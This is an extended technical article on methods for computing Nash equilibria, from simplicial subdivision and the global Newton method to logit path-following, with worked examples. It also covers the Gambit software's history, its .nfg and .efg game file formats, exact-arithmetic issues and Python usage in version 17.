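Every piece of this path is straight, so a program can jump from one corner to the next. Joachim Rosenmüller and Robert Wilson each showed in 1971 that similar paths exist for more players, but those paths are curved. Herings and Peeters distinguish simplicial methods, which replace the curve with a chain of straight pieces and follow that chain exactly, from predictor–corrector methods, which follow the curve itself approximately.

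### Simplicial subdivision

In 1967, Herbert Scarf published a grid method for approximating fixed points, the points that a function leaves unchanged. In 1987, van der Laan, Talman and van der Heyden developed the version that Gambit's simpdiv uses.

The entry game shows the idea in one dimension. Give each grid value of p the label "enter" or "stay out", whichever is better for a firm whose two rivals enter with that probability. The label at p = 0 is "enter" and the label at p = 1 is "stay out", so two neighbouring values somewhere between them must have different labels. The search then proceeds on finer and finer grids:

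1. On a grid of tenths, the label changes between 0.4 and 0.5.
2. On a grid of hundredths, it changes between 0.41 and 0.42.
3. On a grid of thousandths, it changes between 0.414 and 0.415.

For a player with three strategies, the possible mixtures form a triangle, which the grid cuts into small triangles. Each corner of a small triangle has label 1, 2 or 3. Suppose the program enters a small triangle through a side with labels 1 and 2. If the third corner has label 3, the search on this grid is over. Otherwise it has label 1 or 2, so exactly one other side has labels 1 and 2, and the program leaves through that side. As in the Lemke–Howson method, the path can't branch or repeat itself, so it must end. With more players and strategies, the triangles become higher-dimensional shapes called simplices.

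A simplex with all the labels nearly satisfies the equilibrium condition. Each label marks a strategy that does well at one of the corners, and payoffs change little between nearby corners, so the strategies have nearly equal payoffs. A fine enough grid gives an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε above zero. According to the Gambit Project, simpdiv restarts from each approximate answer on a finer grid until the maximum regret is small.

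The method needs expected payoffs but no derivatives. Its main weakness is the size of the grid. With ten players who each have two strategies, and probabilities in steps of 1/16, the grid has 17¹⁰ points, or about 2 × 10¹². The program visits only the points along its path, but the path may be very long.

The choice of starting point can also matter less than a user might hope. Turocy (2016), in *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, ran several Gambit solvers on a game from the economists Richard McKelvey and Andrew McLennan:

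| Strategies of players 1 and 2 | Player 3 plays 1 | Player 3 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 9, 8, 12 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 2 and 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 2 and 2 | 9, 8, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The game has nine equilibria, the most that a three-player game with two strategies per player can have if its equilibria are isolated points. Simpdiv started from five random profiles and reached the same equilibrium every time, the one in which all three players choose strategy 1.

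### The global Newton method

Govindan and Wilson (2003), in *A global Newton method to compute Nash equilibria*, extend the idea of a shrinking bonus to any number of players. Every pure strategy has its own bonus, and one multiplier scales all the bonuses together. The method works as follows:

1. Choose the bonuses so that each player has one strategy with the largest bonus.
2. Set the multiplier so high that those strategies are best whatever the other players do. The game then has one obvious equilibrium.
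3. Calculate how the equilibrium moves as the multiplier changes, take a small step in that direction and correct the error.
4. Change the support when a strategy's probability reaches zero or an unused strategy becomes a best response.
5. Record an equilibrium of the original game whenever the multiplier passes through zero.

The method relies on a 1986 theorem by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens about how equilibria change with payoffs. Herings and Peeters explain that, by this theorem, the equilibria form curves for almost any choice of bonuses, and the program can follow these curves back to the original game. In two-player games the curves consist of straight segments, and the method corresponds to the Lemke–Howson algorithm.

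Gambit's gnm uses code from GameTracer, a package that Ben Blum and Christian Shelton released in 2002. In Turocy's run on the game with nine equilibria, the largest bonuses were on strategy 1 for player 1 and strategy 2 for players 2 and 3. The path started at that profile and passed through the original game seven times, so the program returned seven equilibria. Between crossings, the multiplier on the bonuses was sometimes negative, which turned them into penalties.

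Other bonuses may lead to other equilibria, but no choice of bonuses is guaranteed to find them all. Since August 2026, users of gnm, simpdiv and two other Gambit solvers have been able to fix the seed for random starting points, so others can repeat a run exactly.

The method can also fail on games with infinitely many equilibria. Turocy tried it on a three-player game from a 2004 paper by Robert Nau and colleagues, in which some equilibria form a curve through the middle of the strategy space. The program followed the path almost to the original game, then stopped without returning an equilibrium because its numerical error had grown too large.

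### Why the payoff Jacobian is the main cost

The program needs the payoff Jacobian to find the direction of each step. The Jacobian shows how each strategy's expected payoff changes with the other players' mixing probabilities. The entry for player 1's strategy a and player 2's strategy b is player 1's expected payoff when player 1 plays a, player 2 plays b, and everyone else mixes.

In the game with nine equilibria, let q be the probability that player 3 plays strategy 1. Player 1's strategy 1 then earns 9q against player 2's strategy 1 and 3(1 − q) against player 2's strategy 2. Both payoffs change with q, so the path bends and the program has to recalculate the Jacobian at the next step. A two-player game has no third player to average over, so its payoffs are fixed numbers from the table, and its paths are made of straight pieces.

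The cost of a Jacobian follows from its definition. With n players and s strategies each, it has n(n − 1)s² entries for pairs of different players. Each entry is a sum over sⁿ⁻² combinations of the remaining players' strategies. The total number of terms is

n(n − 1)s² × sⁿ⁻² = (n − 1) × nsⁿ,

which is n − 1 times the size of the whole payoff table. For 20 players with two strategies each, that is about 400 million terms for a single step if the program calculates each entry separately. Once it has the Jacobian, finding the direction means solving about 40 linear equations, which takes only tens of thousands of operations.

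A program can share work between entries, but with an arbitrary payoff table it must still read the payoffs at every step. Action-graph encodings avoid most of this work for games with suitable structure.

### Iterated polymatrix approximation

In 2004, Govindan and Wilson published a faster method that treats the Jacobian at the current profile as fixed. The Jacobian's entries then describe a polymatrix game, in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from two-player games, one against each opponent. This makes the equilibrium conditions linear again, so a variant of the Lemke–Howson method can solve them.

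The solver, which Gambit calls ipa, repeats three operations:

1. Calculate the payoff Jacobian at the current profile.
2. Solve the polymatrix game that it describes.
3. Use the solution to update the profile.

If a profile solves its own polymatrix game, it is an equilibrium of the original game, because the approximation is exact at the profile where the program made it. The updates are not guaranteed to converge to such a profile. Jiang and colleagues describe ipa as often much faster than the global Newton method, and say it can also supply a good starting point for that method.

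When Turocy ran ipa on the game with nine equilibria, it returned only the one that simpdiv had found. On the game with a curve of equilibria, it returned one pure equilibrium and gave no indication that there were others.

### Tracing logit equilibria

A different path begins with players who make mistakes. In the logit version of quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better strategies more often but do not always choose the best. Player i plays strategy aᵢ with probability

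σᵢ(aᵢ) = exp(λuᵢ(aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(λuᵢ(b, σ₋ᵢ)),

where the sum covers all of player i's strategies b. The number λ measures how closely players respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose every strategy equally often, and as λ grows, mistakes become rarer. For almost every game, one path leads from equal probabilities at λ = 0 to a single Nash equilibrium as λ goes to infinity.

Suppose two players each choose A or B. Both earn 2 if they both choose A, both earn 1 if they both choose B, and both earn 0 otherwise. If each plays A with probability p, then A earns 2p and B earns 1 − p, a difference of 3p − 1. The logit condition becomes

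ln(p / (1 − p)) = λ(3p − 1).

Its solutions along the path are:

| λ | Probability of A | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.804 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00009 |

The path tends to p = 1, where both players choose A. Regret rises before it falls, so not every step along the path moves closer to equilibrium.

A predictor–corrector program gets from one row of the table to the next in two stages. At λ = 0, the slope of p with respect to λ is 0.125. The predictor uses that slope to estimate p at λ = 0.5 as 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.5625. The corrector then applies Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the curve with its tangent and solves the resulting linear equation. The first correction gives 0.5986 and the second 0.5979, which satisfies the logit condition to four decimal places. With more players and strategies,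 p becomes a list of probabilities, and the slope is computed from a matrix that includes the payoff Jacobian.

Gambit's logit solver lengthens its steps when Newton's method converges quickly and shortens them when it converges slowly. The solver's method comes from Turocy's 2005 paper, *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*. In 2010, Turocy extended it to game trees, where players choose at each information set.

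The 2005 paper also proves that in 2×2 games the path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the coordination game, this is the equilibrium where both players choose A, because A earns 1 and B only 0.5 against an opponent equally likely to choose either. In the game's two other equilibria, both players choose B or each chooses A with probability 1/3. Logit paths lead to these as well, but these paths exist only for λ above about 3.11 and never meet the path from λ = 0, so a program that starts at equal probabilities misses both equilibria.

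On the game with nine equilibria, the logit solver found the one where players 1 and 2 mix equally and player 3 plays strategy 1. The global Newton run had missed this equilibrium and the one that simpdiv and ipa found. Together, the four solvers found all nine.

Turocy considered the logit tracer the most dependable of these solvers for finding a single equilibrium when there are more than two players. Turocy attributed this to the program having received more careful work than the others, and did not claim that the method was better in theory.

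### When to stop

A logit path reaches a Nash equilibrium only in the limit, so the solver needs a stopping rule. In Turocy's 2016 run, the solver continued until λ passed one million. By λ = 29, player 3's least likely strategy already had a probability below one in a million, but the solver calculated more than 100 further points.

Another problem with a fixed limit on λ is that the right limit depends on whether the payoffs are in dollars or thousands of dollars, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 has the same effect on the logit formula as multiplying λ by 1,000. According to the Gambit Project's *gambit-logit* page, since version 16.2.0 the program has stopped when the maximum regret is a small enough fraction of the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs. This fraction doesn't depend on the units.

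In the coordination game, payoffs range from 0 to 2, so a tolerance of 0.0001 allows a regret of 0.0002. The regret on the path is about 0.0007 at λ = 4, which exceeds this limit, but it is within the limit at λ = 5.

Users can also check an answer from any solver by computing its regret, even if the solver is not guaranteed to converge. The calculation requires only the game and the proposed profile.

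### Folds and bifurcations

A path can turn back at a point called a fold, after which λ must decrease before it can increase again. A program that only raised λ would lose the path there, so path-following programs measure progress along the curve instead.

Bifurcations, where paths meet, are harder to handle. If both players in the coordination game instead earn 1 whether they match on A or on B, equal mixing satisfies the logit condition at every λ. Beyond λ = 2, there are two more solutions, one leading towards A and one towards B. At equal mixing, Newton's method divides by 4 − 2λ, which is zero at λ = 2, where the paths meet, so the slope no longer determines a direction. A program that continues straight ahead reaches the equilibrium where both players mix equally, even though both would do better by agreeing on A or B.

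Tiny changes to the payoffs usually remove a bifurcation. If the payoff for matching on A is 1.01, the path from λ = 0 bends smoothly towards A. Theorems about "almost every" game exclude bifurcations for this reason. But the games people write down are often symmetric or have repeated payoffs, so the exact coincidences that cause bifurcations are common.

In the game with nine equilibria, another path also crosses the one in Turocy's logit trace. Players 1 and 2 mix equally at every point in the trace, and solving the conditions around it shows the crossing near λ = 0.6. The program's 2016 output did not include the crossing. Harris, McCallum and Harré prove in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* that bifurcations in two-player games with two strategies each are always folds or cusps. They also find pairs of opposed bifurcations in games with only one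 Nash equilibrium, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

For Gambit 17.0.0-beta.2, which the Gambit Project's *Install* page lists as unreleased, the developers have refined the small adjustments that the program makes to get past bifurcations. The logit solver will also report any bifurcations it finds and how it handled them.

### The Herings–Peeters homotopy

Herings and Peeters published a method in 2001 that starts from players' beliefs. Each player begins with a prior, a guess about how the others will play, and chooses a best response to it. The program then gradually replaces the prior with the other players' actual strategies. At stage t, player i's payoff is

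t × uᵢ(σ) + (1 − t) × uᵢ(σᵢ, prior₋ᵢ),

so t = 0 uses only the prior and t = 1 is the original game. John Harsanyi proposed this process in 1975, and it became part of the theory that Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed for choosing between equilibria.

Herings and Peeters work through this game:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Row 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 0 |

Suppose each player's prior is that the other is equally likely to choose either strategy. Row 2 then earns 2.5 against 1.5 for row 1, and column 1 earns 3 against 2 for column 2. The path runs as follows:

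| t | Player 1's probability of row 1 | Player 2's probability of column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | rises from 0 to 5/6 | 1 |
| 1/2 to 1 | falls from 5/6 to 2/3 | falls from 1 to 3/4 |

At t = 1 the players reach the game's only equilibrium.

The path has a sharp corner whenever a strategy enters or leaves the support, which makes it hard to follow with a method that relies on slopes. Herings and Peeters remove the corners by using one number α for each strategy. If α is positive, the strategy is a best response and its probability is α². If α is negative, its probability is zero and α² is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff. The probability and the gap both change smoothly as α passes through zero, so the program can follow one smooth curve instead of switching between systems of equations.

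For almost every combination of game and prior, exactly one curve leads from t = 0 to t = 1, and it has no bifurcations. Different priors can lead to different equilibria, so a user can try several priors.

An older Gambit Project manual listed this method as work for future developers. Gambit added the method in version 17.0.0-beta.1, released on 8 September 2026, as the Python function hp_solve and the command gambit-hp. It shares its path-following code with the logit solver. The next beta will cut the time both solvers spend factorising Jacobians to solve the linear equations by about half.

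### Minimising a Lyapunov function

Gambit's liap minimizes a Lyapunov function instead of following a path of equilibria. The function assigns each profile a number that is zero at Nash equilibria and positive everywhere else. One such function adds up the squares of what each player could gain by switching to each better strategy. The program starts at a random profile and uses derivatives to choose a direction that lowers the function's value.

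The function may have local minima where its value is still above zero. A program that reaches one stops there without an equilibrium, because every small move increases the function's value. The Gambit Project warns that liap may not find "all, or even any" equilibria. An older version of the manual, archived by Debian, describes a remedy in which the program restarts from new random profiles until one succeeds or it runs out of attempts.

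The global Newton and Herings–Peeters methods follow paths that provably lead to an equilibrium for almost every game, though in practice rounding errors or lack of time can also make them fail. By contrast, liap may not find an equilibrium from a given starting point even with perfect arithmetic and unlimited time.

### Path-following on game trees

*Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (Hou, 2026) applies path-following directly to game trees. The method uses the sequence form, which assigns a probability to each sequence of a player's own moves instead of to each complete plan for the game. This keeps the number of unknowns roughly proportional to the size of the tree.

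Hou avoids corners by keeping every probability above zero until the end of the path. Each player maximises the real payoff, weighted by 1 − t, plus a logarithmic term, weighted by t. The logarithmic term acts as a barrier because it falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. The path can start at t = 1 from any profile in which every move has positive probability, and t falls towards zero along it.

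At an equilibrium, a sequence that falls short of the best has probability zero, so its probability times its shortfall is zero. Along Hou's path, this product for the sequences that end a player's moves equals t times the starting probability, so it shrinks to zero as t does. Hou proves that after almost any small enough adjustment to the equations, a smooth path leads from the starting profile to a Nash equilibrium.

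Hou tested two versions of the method, which differ in their logarithmic terms, on random trees with whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10. Each setting had 20 games. The table shows some of the results, with a slash between the two versions. The paper gives no unit for the times, but they are probably in seconds.

| Players | Depth of tree | Actions per move | Unknowns | Median time | Failures |
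|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 49 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 0% / 0% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 193 | 157 / 122 | 0% / 0% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 385 | 1,048 / 989 | 25% / 15% |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 193 | 709 / 749 | 10% / 20% |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 241 | 151 / 159 | 0% / 0% |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 221 | 308 / 322 | 0% / 0% |

The four-player trees have a different structure from the three-player ones, so the two groups are not directly comparable. A run counted as a failure if it exceeded a limit on time or steps before t fell below 0.0001, so some of the failures might have succeeded with more time.

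In the three-player tests, the number of unknowns rose about eightfold from depth 5 to depth 8, and the median time rose about 200-fold. The median number of steps less than doubled, so most of the extra time came from slower steps. Hou calls the method computationally efficient, but the tests compare only its two versions with each other, so they do not show whether it is faster than Gambit's logit solver or any other existing program.

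## Gambit and its payoff-table file, from the 1980s to version 17

Most of the solvers described so far come with Gambit, which reads normal-form games from plain text .nfg files. The format has changed much less than the program. According to the Gambit Project's *Chadwick Gambit*, every version since 0.94, from the mid-1990s, can read these files.

### From a BASIC program to a Python package

Richard McKelvey wrote the first version of Gambit in BASIC at the California Institute of Technology in the mid-1980s. According to the Gambit Project's *About Gambit*, he and Bruce Bell ported it to C around 1990, and the first public version, 0.13, followed in 1991 and 1992. The earliest journal article known to mention Gambit is a 1992 paper by Robert Wilson, who later helped develop the global Newton method.

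A US National Science Foundation grant to McKelvey and Andrew McLennan then paid for a complete rewrite in C++. Theodore Turocy, who joined in 1993 as principal developer, has led the project since 2002. Version 0.94 came out in 1994, 0.96 in 1999 and 0.97 in 2002.

Alessandro Andrioni and Stephen Kunath wrote the first Python interface in 2011 and 2012 with support from Google's Summer of Code, which pays new contributors to open-source software. The interface became part of Gambit 13, and Gambit 14 added action-graph games. The Gambit Project's *An overview of Gambit* describes a plan to release a new version every August and number it after the year. The plan did not last, as version 16.0.2 came out in January 2022 and version 16.1.0 in November 2023.

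Releases became more frequent after September 2023, when the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, began to support the work. Rahul Savani joined Turocy as co-lead that year.

| Version | Date | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 16.3.0 | January 2025 | Separate functions for each file format; links to lrsnash and to PHCpack, which solves polynomial equations |
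| 16.4.0 | September 2025 | Removal of the older functions for reading and writing games |
| 16.5.0 | January 2026 | Warnings about empty or duplicate labels |
| 16.6.0 | March 2026 | A linear-time search for subgames, the parts of a tree that are games in their own right |
| 16.7.0 | July 2026 | Compulsory labels; import of games from the OpenSpiel library |
| 17.0.0-alpha.1 to alpha.3 | August 2026 | Labels in place of most Python objects; command-line tools rewritten in Python |
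| 17.0.0-beta.1 | 8 September 2026 | The Herings–Peeters solver; a new way to refer to positions in a tree |

The newest release is 17.0.0-beta.1, and the Gambit Project's changelog has no entry for a final version 17. The installation page lists beta.1 as the "current stable release", although its name marks it as a test version. The project's home page, *The package for computation in game theory*, gives the command `pip install pygambit` for the latest release and `pip install --pre pygambit` for the preview. Python's installer normally skips test versions, so the first command should install 16.7.0.

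### The .nfg file, token by token

This is a complete .nfg file for the 3×2 game from the earlier sections:

```
NFG 1 R "The 3x2 game" { "Player 1" "Player 2" } { 3 2 }

3 3 2 2 0 3 3 2 5 6 6 1
```

The Gambit Project's *The strategic game (.nfg) file format, payoff version* explains each part:

| Token | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `NFG` | The file contains a game in strategic (normal) form |
| `1` | The version of the format, which is always 1 |
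| `R` | Once a mark for files with rational numbers, now the same in every new file |
| `"The 3x2 game"` | The title |
| `{ "Player 1" "Player 2" }` | The players' names, in order and without commas |
| `{ 3 2 }` | The number of strategies each player has |
| `3 3 2 2 …` | The payoffs |

A comment in quotation marks may follow the strategy counts. Outside quotation marks, spaces and line breaks only separate tokens, so the whole file could be one long line.

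The payoffs come in groups, one group for each strategy profile, with player 1's payoff first. The first player's strategy changes fastest:

| Payoffs | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 3 | row 1 | column 1 |
| 2 2 | row 2 | column 1 |
| 0 3 | row 3 | column 1 |
| 3 2 | row 1 | column 2 |
| 5 6 | row 2 | column 2 |
| 6 1 | row 3 | column 2 |

After row 3, player 1's strategy returns to 1 and player 2's goes up by one. The manual mistakenly assigns the fourth pair of payoffs to player 1's second strategy and player 2's first, but that profile already has the second pair. By the manual's own rule, the fourth pair belongs to player 1's first strategy and player 2's second.

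For any number of players, the group for the profile (a₁, a₂, a₃, …) is at position

1 + (a₁ − 1) + (a₂ − 1)s₁ + (a₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …,

where sᵢ is player i's number of strategies. Row 2 against column 2 is at position 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, and the fifth pair in the file is indeed 5 6.

People who type in a table by hand tend to go row by row, which gives 3 3 3 2 2 2 5 6 0 3 6 1. Since version 16.3.0, Gambit has rejected an .nfg file with the wrong number of payoffs, but this list also has twelve, so it passes the check. Gambit would read it as this game:

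| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 6 |
| Row 2 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row 3 | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |

The original game has a pure equilibrium at row 1 and column 1, but the scrambled one has no pure equilibrium. A solver would report correct equilibria for the scrambled game instead of the original.

### Storing each result once

In the second version of the format, the file lists the possible results, called outcomes, and then gives the number of one outcome for each profile. McKelvey and McLennan's three-player game with nine equilibria is a good example, because half of its eight profiles give everyone zero:

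```
NFG 1 R "Nine equilibria" { "Player 1" "Player 2" "Player 3" }
{ { "1" "2" } { "1" "2" } { "1" "2" } }
{ { "A" 9, 8, 12 } { "B" 9, 8, 2 } { "C" 3, 4, 6 } }

1 0 0 2 0 3 3 0
```

The second line lists each player's strategies by name, instead of the strategy counts used in the payoff version. The third line defines three outcomes, each with a label and one payoff per player. Gambit numbers them 1, 2 and 3 in the order they appear. The Gambit Project's *The strategic game (.nfg) file format, outcome version* explains that 0 stands for the null outcome, which gives every player a payoff of zero.

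The last line follows the same counting order as before. Its first entry means that outcome A results when all three players choose strategy 1. The two 3s mean that outcome C results when player 3 chooses strategy 2 and the other two players choose different strategies from each other.

This file has nine payoffs and eight outcome numbers, 17 in all, while the payoff version needs 24. In general, with n players, P profiles and k outcomes other than the null one, the two versions need

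- payoff version: nP numbers
- outcome version: nk + P numbers.

The outcome version is smaller only if k is less than P(n − 1)/n, which for two players means fewer than half as many outcomes as profiles. The 3×2 game has a different outcome in each of its six cells, so the outcome version would take 18 numbers instead of 12. Selten's game from the earlier section, which the manual uses as its sample, has four different outcomes, and its outcome version takes 14 numbers instead of 12.

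Gambit does not necessarily check for duplicate outcomes either. *Python interface to Gambit library*, a Gambit Project page for an older release, shows Selten's game being loaded and printed with six outcomes, two of which duplicate others.

The saving is larger with many players and few outcomes. Suppose 20 people vote on a motion that needs 11 votes, and nobody gains or loses anything if it fails. The file needs only one outcome, with 20 payoffs, but it still needs 1,048,576 outcome numbers. The payoff version would need 20,971,520 numbers.

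That is nearly the best possible case. Every profile needs an outcome number, because the position in the list is the only link between a profile and its result. The outcome version is therefore at most n times smaller than the payoff version. Each extra voter still doubles its length, so it is not compact in the sense that matters for large games.

The format has no way to express rules, even one that a person can state in a sentence, like the voting rule. The Gambit Project's *Game representation formats* describes its file formats as low-level, with no parameters or macros. An economist who wants to see how an equilibrium changes as a cost rises from 1 to 10 has to generate a separate game for each cost, usually with a short program.

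### Exact numbers

Payoffs in a file can be whole numbers, decimals or fractions, and Gambit stores all of them exactly. It treats 0.1 and 1/10 as the same number.

Versions up to 0.97 stored decimals in binary floating point, which cannot represent 0.1 exactly. The nearest standard double-precision number is

3602879701896397 / 36028797018963968,

which is slightly more than 1/10. A solver that used exact fractions would then carry out exact arithmetic on the wrong number.

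Errors this small can matter because equilibria depend on ties. Suppose row 1 gives player 1 a payoff of 0.1 against one column and 0.2 against the other, while row 2 always gives 0.15. If player 2 plays each column half the time, both rows have an expected payoff of 0.15. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, row 1's expected payoff comes out as 0.15000000000000002 and row 2's as 0.15, so a program that tests for equality would identify only row 1 as a best response.

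Users of the Python package can still run into this problem because Python stores decimals in floating point. The Gambit Project's *User guide* gives the example of a chance move with three equally likely results. If the user enters each probability as `1/3`, Python calculates a rounded decimal before passing it to Gambit. Gambit reads each one as 0.3333333333333333, calculates their sum as 0.9999999999999999, and rejects them. If the user instead enters the text `"1/3"`, in quotation marks, Gambit stores the exact fraction.

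Payoffs follow the same conversion rules but don't have to add up to a fixed total, so Gambit reports no error when a payoff is rounded. The user guide recommends whole numbers, text strings or Gambit's own fraction and decimal types.

### A short session in Python

Suppose the file for the 3×2 game is called `game.nfg`. These lines load it, solve it and check the answers:

```
import pygambit as gbt

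g = gbt.read_nfg("game.nfg")
result = gbt.nash.lcp_solve(g)

for eqm in result.equilibria:
    print(eqm, eqm.max_regret())
```

The solver returns an object containing a list of equilibria, the name of the method and its settings. The function `max_regret()` returns the largest regret of any player. On this game, lcp finds all three equilibria, and because it works in fractions, each has a regret of exactly 0.

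Python users can also create the game without typing a file:

```
A = [[3, 3], [2, 5], [0, 6]]
B = [[3, 2], [2, 6], [3, 1]]
g = gbt.Game.from_arrays(A, B)
g.to_nfg("game.nfg")
```

Here A contains player 1's payoffs and B contains player 2's. Both list them row by row, as in a printed table, and `to_nfg` puts the numbers into the order that the file requires. This avoids the scrambling error described above.

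Solvers that use decimals need a limit on how much regret to accept, which Gambit calls `maxregret`. The user guide shows its effect on a one-card poker game between Alice and Bob, where Alice sees whether the card is a king or a queen and can bluff by raising with a queen:

| Solver | `maxregret` | Probability of bluffing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| lcp | not needed | 1/3 | 0 |
| logit | 0.00000001 | 0.33333339 | 0.00000004 |
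| logit | 0.0001 | 0.33384 | 0.00038 |

The regrets in the last two rows are larger than `maxregret` but within the limit, which Gambit calculates by multiplying `maxregret` by the range of payoffs. The range here is 4, from a loss of 2 to a gain of 2, so the limit in the last row is 0.0004.

The same setting can be stricter if the user solves the game as a table instead of a tree. The table averages each payoff over the two possible cards, which removes some of the extremes. The most either player can win on average is 1.5, which Bob gets if he always matches a raise and Alice folds with a king and raises with a queen. The range of payoffs shrinks to 3, so a `maxregret` of 0.0001 allows a regret of only 0.0003.

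### Which solver for which game

The Gambit Project's *Equilibrium computation* lists eleven solvers. Each has a Python function such as `lcp_solve` and a command such as `gambit-lcp`. In the table below, "tree" means the solver can work directly on a game in extensive form. The others first convert a tree to a payoff table.

| Solver | Players | Works on | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| enumpure | any number | table or tree | every pure equilibrium |
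| enummixed | 2 | table | every extreme equilibrium, exactly |
| enumpoly | any number | table or tree | the equilibria it finds by searching supports |
| lp | 2, constant-sum | table or tree | one equilibrium, exactly |
| lcp | 2 | table or tree | the equilibria its paths reach, exactly |
| liap | any number | table or tree | an approximate equilibrium, or none |
| logit | any number | table or tree | one approximate equilibrium |
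| simpdiv | any number | table | one approximate equilibrium |
| ipa | any number | table | an approximate equilibrium, if it converges |
| gnm | any number | table | one or more approximate equilibria |
| hp | any number | table | one approximate equilibrium, which depends on the prior |

Like lcp, the lp and enummixed solvers can also use floating-point numbers. On the poker game, gnm gives the probability of bluffing as 0.33333333333866677, while lcp gives 1/3. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how often to bluff, but an exact fraction is easier to recognise and to check in a proof.

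For a small two-player game, enummixed is the natural first choice because it is the only solver in the list that guarantees every extreme equilibrium. No solver offers an equivalent guarantee for games with three or more players. Enumpoly attempts a complete search of these games, but it limits the work on each support and may report incomplete results.

### What version 17 changed for users

In version 17, Python programs refer to players, strategies and outcomes by label instead of by object, which is the change most likely to break existing programs. In version 16, each of these was a Python object with its own functions, and a program had to keep the object to refer to it. In the Gambit Project's *Stripped-down poker*, a tutorial for the new version, the list of players is `['Alice', 'Bob']`.

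The way to set a payoff has changed twice:

| Version | Code |
|---|---|
| Old Python interface | `g[0,0][0] = 8` |
| 16.6 | `g["Cooperate", "Cooperate"]["Tom"] = -1` |
| 17 | `g.set_outcome_payoffs("Both cooperate", {"Tom": -1, "Jerry": -1})` |

The first line refers to players and strategies by position, counting from 0, so a reader has to know their order to understand it. The second uses names but changes one player's payoff at a time. The third requires a payoff for every player, so nobody can leave one out by accident.

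Names can replace objects only if no two players have the same name and no player has two strategies with the same name, so the developers warned about duplicate labels in version 16.5 and banned them in 16.7. Once labels were unique, strategy objects added no information, and the developers removed them in August 2026. The session that loads and solves the 3×2 game uses none of the removed features.

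In version 17, a table made in Python with `Game.new_table` now starts with the null outcome in every cell, and `Game.make_outcome` can attach one set of payoffs to many profiles at once. For the voting game, a program could create the single outcome and attach it to every profile where the motion passes, though it would still have to identify all those profiles.

The command-line tools keep their names, but they are now Python programs instead of compiled C++ ones. The developers removed gambit-convert, which turned payoff tables into HTML or LaTeX for printing. The graphical interface now computes equilibria itself. It used to run the command-line tools as separate programs, so users had to install them where it could find them.

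Programs can also act on each equilibrium as soon as a solver finds it. This is useful with gnm, which in earlier versions reported nothing until the run ended.

When the Turing Institute began supporting the Gambit Project, the project announced the broader aim of developing a new way to express games, including those "too large to represent explicitly". The changelog up to beta.2 lists no such encoding.

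## Game trees: the .efg file and the sequence form, from 1994

A game tree records the order of moves and what each player knows when moving, which a payoff table leaves out. Gambit stores game trees in text files with the extension .efg. According to the Gambit Project, the format dates from about 1994 and replaced an earlier one with the extension .dt1.

### The .efg file, node by node

This file describes the one-card poker game from the previous section. If Alice raises, Bob matches or folds without seeing the card.

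```
EFG 2 R "One-card poker" { "Alice" "Bob" }

c "" 1 "Deal" { "King" 1/2 "Queen" 1/2 } 0
p "" 1 1 "King" { "Raise" "Fold" } 0
p "" 2 1 "Alice raised" { "Match" "Fold" } 0
t "" 1 "Alice wins 2" { 2 -2 }
t "" 2 "Alice wins 1" { 1 -1 }
t "" 3 "Alice loses 1" { -1 1 }
p "" 1 2 "Queen" { "Raise" "Fold" } 0
p "" 2 1 0
t "" 4 "Alice loses 2" { -2 2 }
t "" 2
t "" 3
```

After the header, each line describes one node. The first letter is `c` for a chance move, `p` for a player's move or `t` for an endpoint. Bob's first line reads as follows:

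| Token | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `p` | A player moves here |
| `""` | The node's name, left empty |
| `2` | The player's number, so Bob |
| `1` | Bob's information set 1 |
| `"Alice raised"` | The name of that information set |
| `{ "Match" "Fold" }` | The actions |
| `0` | No payoff at this node |

The file lists the nodes in prefix order, with each node followed by everything below its first action, then everything below its second. Here the king's whole branch comes before the queen's. The file needs no brackets or indentation to show the tree's shape, because the number of actions at a node is also the number of branches that follow it.

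Bob's second node is `p "" 2 1 0`. It has the same player and information-set numbers as the first, which means that Bob cannot tell the two nodes apart. The line omits the name and actions because they appear earlier in the file. A file may repeat them, but the Gambit Project treats any mismatch with the first description as an error. Outcomes follow the same rule, so `t "" 2` means that Alice wins 1 again.

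These numbers affect the solution. If Bob's second node belonged to a new information set 2, Bob would know the card, so he would fold against a king and match against a queen. Alice's expected payoff in equilibrium would fall from 1/3 to 0.

Payoffs can also appear partway through a tree, and Gambit adds up those along each path. If raising cost Alice a fee of 1, the file could record the fee at Bob's two nodes instead of subtracting it at four endpoints. According to the Gambit Project's changelog, Gambit's sequence-form solvers returned wrong answers for such games until version 16.5.0, released in January 2026. Older results for these games are worth recomputing.

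### What happens when a tree becomes a table

A strategy in a payoff table specifies an action at each of the player's information sets, so a player with k information sets and two actions at each has 2ᵏ strategies.

The reduced strategic form merges strategies that differ only in moves that the player's own earlier choices rule out. Suppose a player can stop or continue at each of ten points in a row, and stopping ends the game. The player has 1,024 strategies, but the reduced form has only 11, one for stopping at each of the ten points and one for never stopping.

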